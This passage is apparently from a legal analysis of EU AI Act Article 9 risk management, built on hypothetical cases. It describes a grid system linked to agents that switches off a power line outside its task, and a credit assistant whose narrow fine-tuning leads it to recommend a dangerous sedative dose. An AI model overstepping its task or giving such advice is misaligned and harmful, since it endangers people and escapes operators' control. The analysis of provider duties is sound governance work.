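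The duty arose before the update went live, because risk management continues throughout the system's life. The hiring company had this duty even if the model's developer had not given the company the technical information it needed. Punzi and colleagues warn that this can happen.

The rejected applicants may find it hard to get compensation. In some member states, including Germany, they could sue more easily if Article 9 is meant to protect individuals. Schuett left open in 2022 whether it is. A recital to the proposal mentioned risks to affected persons, but risk management could also be seen as an organisational duty that protects them only indirectly.

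### Case 2: a credit assistant gives dangerous advice

A software company sells banks an assistant that scores consumer loan applications and discusses them with applicants in a chat window. In April 2028 the company fine-tunes the model on 5,000 old conversations between loan advisers and customers. It tests the scores and finds that they are accurate and fair. It does not know that many of the advisers were steering customers towards loans they could not afford. In July an applicant mentions in the chat that she can't sleep, and the assistant recommends a dangerous dose of a sedative. She takes it and ends up in hospital.

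The scoring function brings the product under Article 9. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, systems that assess people's creditworthiness for consumer loans are high-risk, but assistants that only help applicants fill in the form are not, even if they explain how an answer may affect the chance of approval. If the company had sold the chat window separately as such an assistant, Article 9 would not have covered its advice, although the applicant would have been just as ill. Selling it separately would not avoid Article 9 if the chat influenced the credit decision, because the draft guidelines treat such combinations as one system.

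Health advice is outside the assistant's intended purpose, but people predictably ask chat assistants about unrelated topics, so the risk falls under point (b), as foreseeable misuse. If the applicant had asked only about her loan and the assistant had given health advice anyway, she would have been using it as intended and point (a) would apply.

The difference matters because, on the narrow reading of Article 9, the company must evaluate risks of misuse but need not reduce them. The 2021 proposal, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino reproduce, explicitly required the remaining risk to be acceptable under foreseeable misuse too. The final text still requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but doesn't mention misuse. A provider could argue that misuse was left out deliberately, and an authority could reply that the requirement now applies without any condition.

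Researchers first reported in February 2025 that narrow fine-tuning can cause bad behaviour on unrelated subjects, and bad financial advice is one of the kinds of data that later produced the effect. The test is cheap. Suppose the company puts eight general questions to the model 100 times each. If 1% of the answers are harmful, the chance of seeing at least one is:

1 − 0.99^800 ≈ 99.97%

The company would also have to repeat the test in loan conversations, which resemble the training data.

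The company could have reduced the risk without knowing that the training had gone wrong. It could have blocked subjects other than loans, or used the fine-tuned model only for scoring and the original model for conversation. It could also have read a sample of the old conversations.

Most of the readings would have required the company to look for this problem before release. The company must also report a serious incident after the applicant's hospital stay. The bank has its own duty to monitor the assistant, but it did not choose the training data. The developer of the underlying model did not choose the data either, and never saw it.

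### Case 3: a grid system acts outside its task

In February 2028 a company releases a system that detects abnormal patterns in an electricity grid's data and advises control-room staff on load distribution and shutdowns. The company knows the system can read sensor data but cannot operate switches. In September a grid operator connects it to a maintenance-planning agent and to tools that can operate switches. The operator's staff ask the combined system to sort through a backlog of false alarms. It switches off the line that keeps triggering them, and 3,000 homes lose power for four hours. A man who depends on a breathing machine at home is seriously injured.

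It is hard to tell whether Article 9 covers the original system. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classifies anomaly detection as high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown procedures. The page excludes anomaly detection that only gives a human operator extra information, and software that warns of outages as one precaution among several. It even excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances, while accepting that a malfunction could affect grid stability. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this high-risk category "a narrow gateway", and the Commission's examples are so similar that the outcome may depend on how the provider words its documentation.

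Under the draft guidelines, the system must meet a second condition to be high-risk. Its user must be an organisation that a member state has designated as a critical entity. These organisations do not have to tell their suppliers about this status. The European Commission suggests that they can instead require compliance in their purchasing contracts, but a provider whose customers don't do this may not know whether Article 9 applies to its product. The rest of this case assumes that both conditions hold.

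The risk comes from interaction with other systems, which the Act's definition of misuse covers. Evidence that agents exceed their tasks became public in 2026, above all through the UK AI Security Institute's July test, which was a cybersecurity exercise. By 2028 the provider can know that agents sometimes overstep, but not how often they would in a control room.

The provider could have reduced the risk at little cost by making the connection read-only, requiring a person to confirm every action that followed from the system's advice, or warning operators not to connect the system to switches.

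The provider and the operator both had duties in this case. If the connection was foreseeable, the provider had to consider it before release. After release, it had to monitor how the system interacted with others. From September the operator probably became a provider too under Article 25, because giving the system control over switches is likely to be a substantial modification. It then had to do its own risk management before using the combination. If the original system had not been high-risk, the original provider would have had no duty under Article 9, and the operator would probably have taken on the whole duty by giving the system a safety function.

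### The results

The table describes the position on the date of each assessment, except in the last two rows, which include later duties.

| Question | Case 1: hiring, June 2028 | Case 2: credit, April 2028 | Case 3: grid, February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Article 9 cover the system? | Yes | Yes, because it scores applicants | Only if it has a safety function and the operator is a critical entity |
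| Does it cover the risk? | Yes, in intended use | Yes, as foreseeable misuse | Yes, if the connection was foreseeable |
| Could investigation have detected the risk? | Yes | Yes | Only something similar |
| Would an informed average risk manager have foreseen it? | Ethnicity yes, health probably | Unclear | Yes, in general terms |
| Was looking for it worth the cost? | Yes | Yes | Depends on the weight given to safety |
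| Would the state of the art have revealed it? | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| Could design have reduced it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did a duty arise only after release? | No | Probably not | For the operator, yes |
| Who bore the duty? | The software company | The software company | The software company, and later probably the operator |

### Where the readings disagree

In the hiring case, the only doubt is whether an average risk manager would have thought of health. Under Article 9's recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers should "when relevant, involve experts and external stakeholders" in choosing their risk management measures. A manager who had consulted a disability organisation would probably have heard about gaps in CVs. The recital and the Commission's own reference to disabilities make it hard to defend a search that covered only sex, age and ethnicity.

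In the credit case, foreseeability depends on whom the court treats as average. A risk manager at a credit software company may never have heard that narrow training can have broad effects, but someone who fine-tunes language models for a living should have by 2028. The fine-tuner seems the fairer comparison, because the company chose to fine-tune a model and should have the expertise to do it. The state of the art also supports foreseeability, provided that broad testing after fine-tuning has become accepted practice by then.

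The readings differ most on the grid case. Nobody could have detected this exact behaviour on the release date, because the operator had not yet built the combination. The provider could have attached a comparable agent, though, and might have seen similar behaviour. Whether that is enough depends on how closely a test has to match the later event.

An average risk manager would know that operators connect software and that agents overstep, but would be unlikely to have predicted this particular switch. Like the British case about the paraffin lamp, an American case suggests that this does not matter. In United Novelty Co., a company used large quantities of gasoline to clean machines, and a burning rat set off an explosion. The court held the company liable because a gasoline explosion was foreseeable, even though the rat was not. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) discusses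 the case and extends its reasoning to AI, arguing that if models of a certain kind are known to behave erratically, the form the accident takes should not matter.

This goes too far as a general rule, because "erratic behaviour" usually doesn't point to any particular precaution. In the grid case, though, the obvious precaution is to keep agents away from the switches.

The cost-benefit reading is sensitive to the figures. Suppose it costs €300,000 to simulate a control room and test the system with common agents. An accident would cost €40 million, and finding the problem in time would avert 80% of that, or €32 million. The provider puts the chance that a customer lets agents operate switches at 20%, and the chance that they then cause such an accident at 2%. The expected benefit of the test is:

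0.20 × 0.02 × €32,000,000 = €128,000

If the provider only has to weigh cost against expected benefit, it may skip the test. If the law required it to spend up to three times the expected benefit on safety, the limit would be €384,000 and it would have to run the test. Making the connection read-only, however, might cost a few thousand euros, well below the expected benefit. A provider that had thought about the connection at all could have taken this precaution without running the test.

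The state of the art is unclear because it differs between industries. AI testers recommend retesting a model when it gets new tools, but suppliers of grid software may not do this. The recital refers to "the state of the art in AI", which suggests that the AI testers' practice is the right comparison. But that sentence is about choosing measures, and the provider would argue that it doesn't apply to finding risks.

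### Changing one fact

Suppose that Article 9 had already applied in June 2023 and that the hiring company had assessed its larger model then, four months before *Beyond Memorization* appeared. Investigation could still have detected the inference, because the model already had the ability. The company would probably be excused on the other three readings, because an average risk manager would not have heard of the ability, there was no accepted test for it, and the company had little basis for estimating how likely it was. On those readings, the risk would have been foreseeable only if it were described more generally, for example as harm to ethnic minorities.

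The ability and the harm also became foreseeable at different times. In 2024 a provider could have accepted that models infer traits and still argued that nobody had shown that these inferences affected decisions about job applicants. That argument became much weaker in 2025, when Kearney and colleagues published their results on salaries.

In the credit case, suppose the model's developer wrote to its customers in March 2028 to warn that one of them had fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice, and that the model had then given people dangerous health advice. The average risk manager who had read this letter would foresee the risk, so it would be foreseeable under all four readings. It might even count as known, because the harm had already happened elsewhere. If the letter arrived in June instead, the company could still argue that it had complied in April. But it would have had to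 deal with the risk once the letter arrived, and it had several weeks to do so before the applicant asked about her sleep.

In the grid case, suppose that researchers published a study in January 2028, a month before release. They had connected several control-room assistants to agents and found that one in ten of these combinations operated a switch with serious consequences. If the provider replaces its 2% with this figure, the expected benefit of the test becomes:

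0.20 × 0.10 × €32,000,000 = €640,000

The test is now worth more than twice its cost, so under the cost-benefit reading the provider must run it, even if safety gets no extra weight. The provider could also copy the researchers' set-up, which makes it harder to argue that investigation could not have found the problem. The state of the art would remain unclear, because a month is too short for a new test to become accepted practice.

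### How soon a publication counts

A new paper affects the cost-benefit reading first, because a provider that finds it must revise its estimate at once. The paper may also make the test cheaper. Kearney and colleagues, for example, published tools for checking how signs of identity in people's wording affect a model's decisions.

An average risk manager will usually learn of a finding later, through guidance written for the industry. Punzi and colleagues worked with software developers and compliance staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo to develop their checklist for recruitment systems. Such work can bring research to people who don't read machine learning papers. The state of the art changes last, once providers generally use the new method.

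A single paper may also be wrong, or may apply only to the models tested. In the antibiotics cases, the EU court required risks to be adequately supported by scientific data. The evidence on trait inference meets that standard far better in 2028 than in late 2023, because by 2028 several groups have found related effects with different models and kinds of text. For the grid system, a single study would be weaker evidence, but the possible harm is severe enough that a careful provider should not wait for a second.

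Because Article 9 requires regular reviews, papers published after release count too. The hiring company cannot reasonably read all research on language models, but it can be expected to follow work on hiring and on inferring personal traits.

Unpublished findings do not help the companies that build on a model. If the developer in the credit case had noticed the dangerous advice and told nobody, it could not have called the risk unforeseeable, but on some readings its customers still could have.
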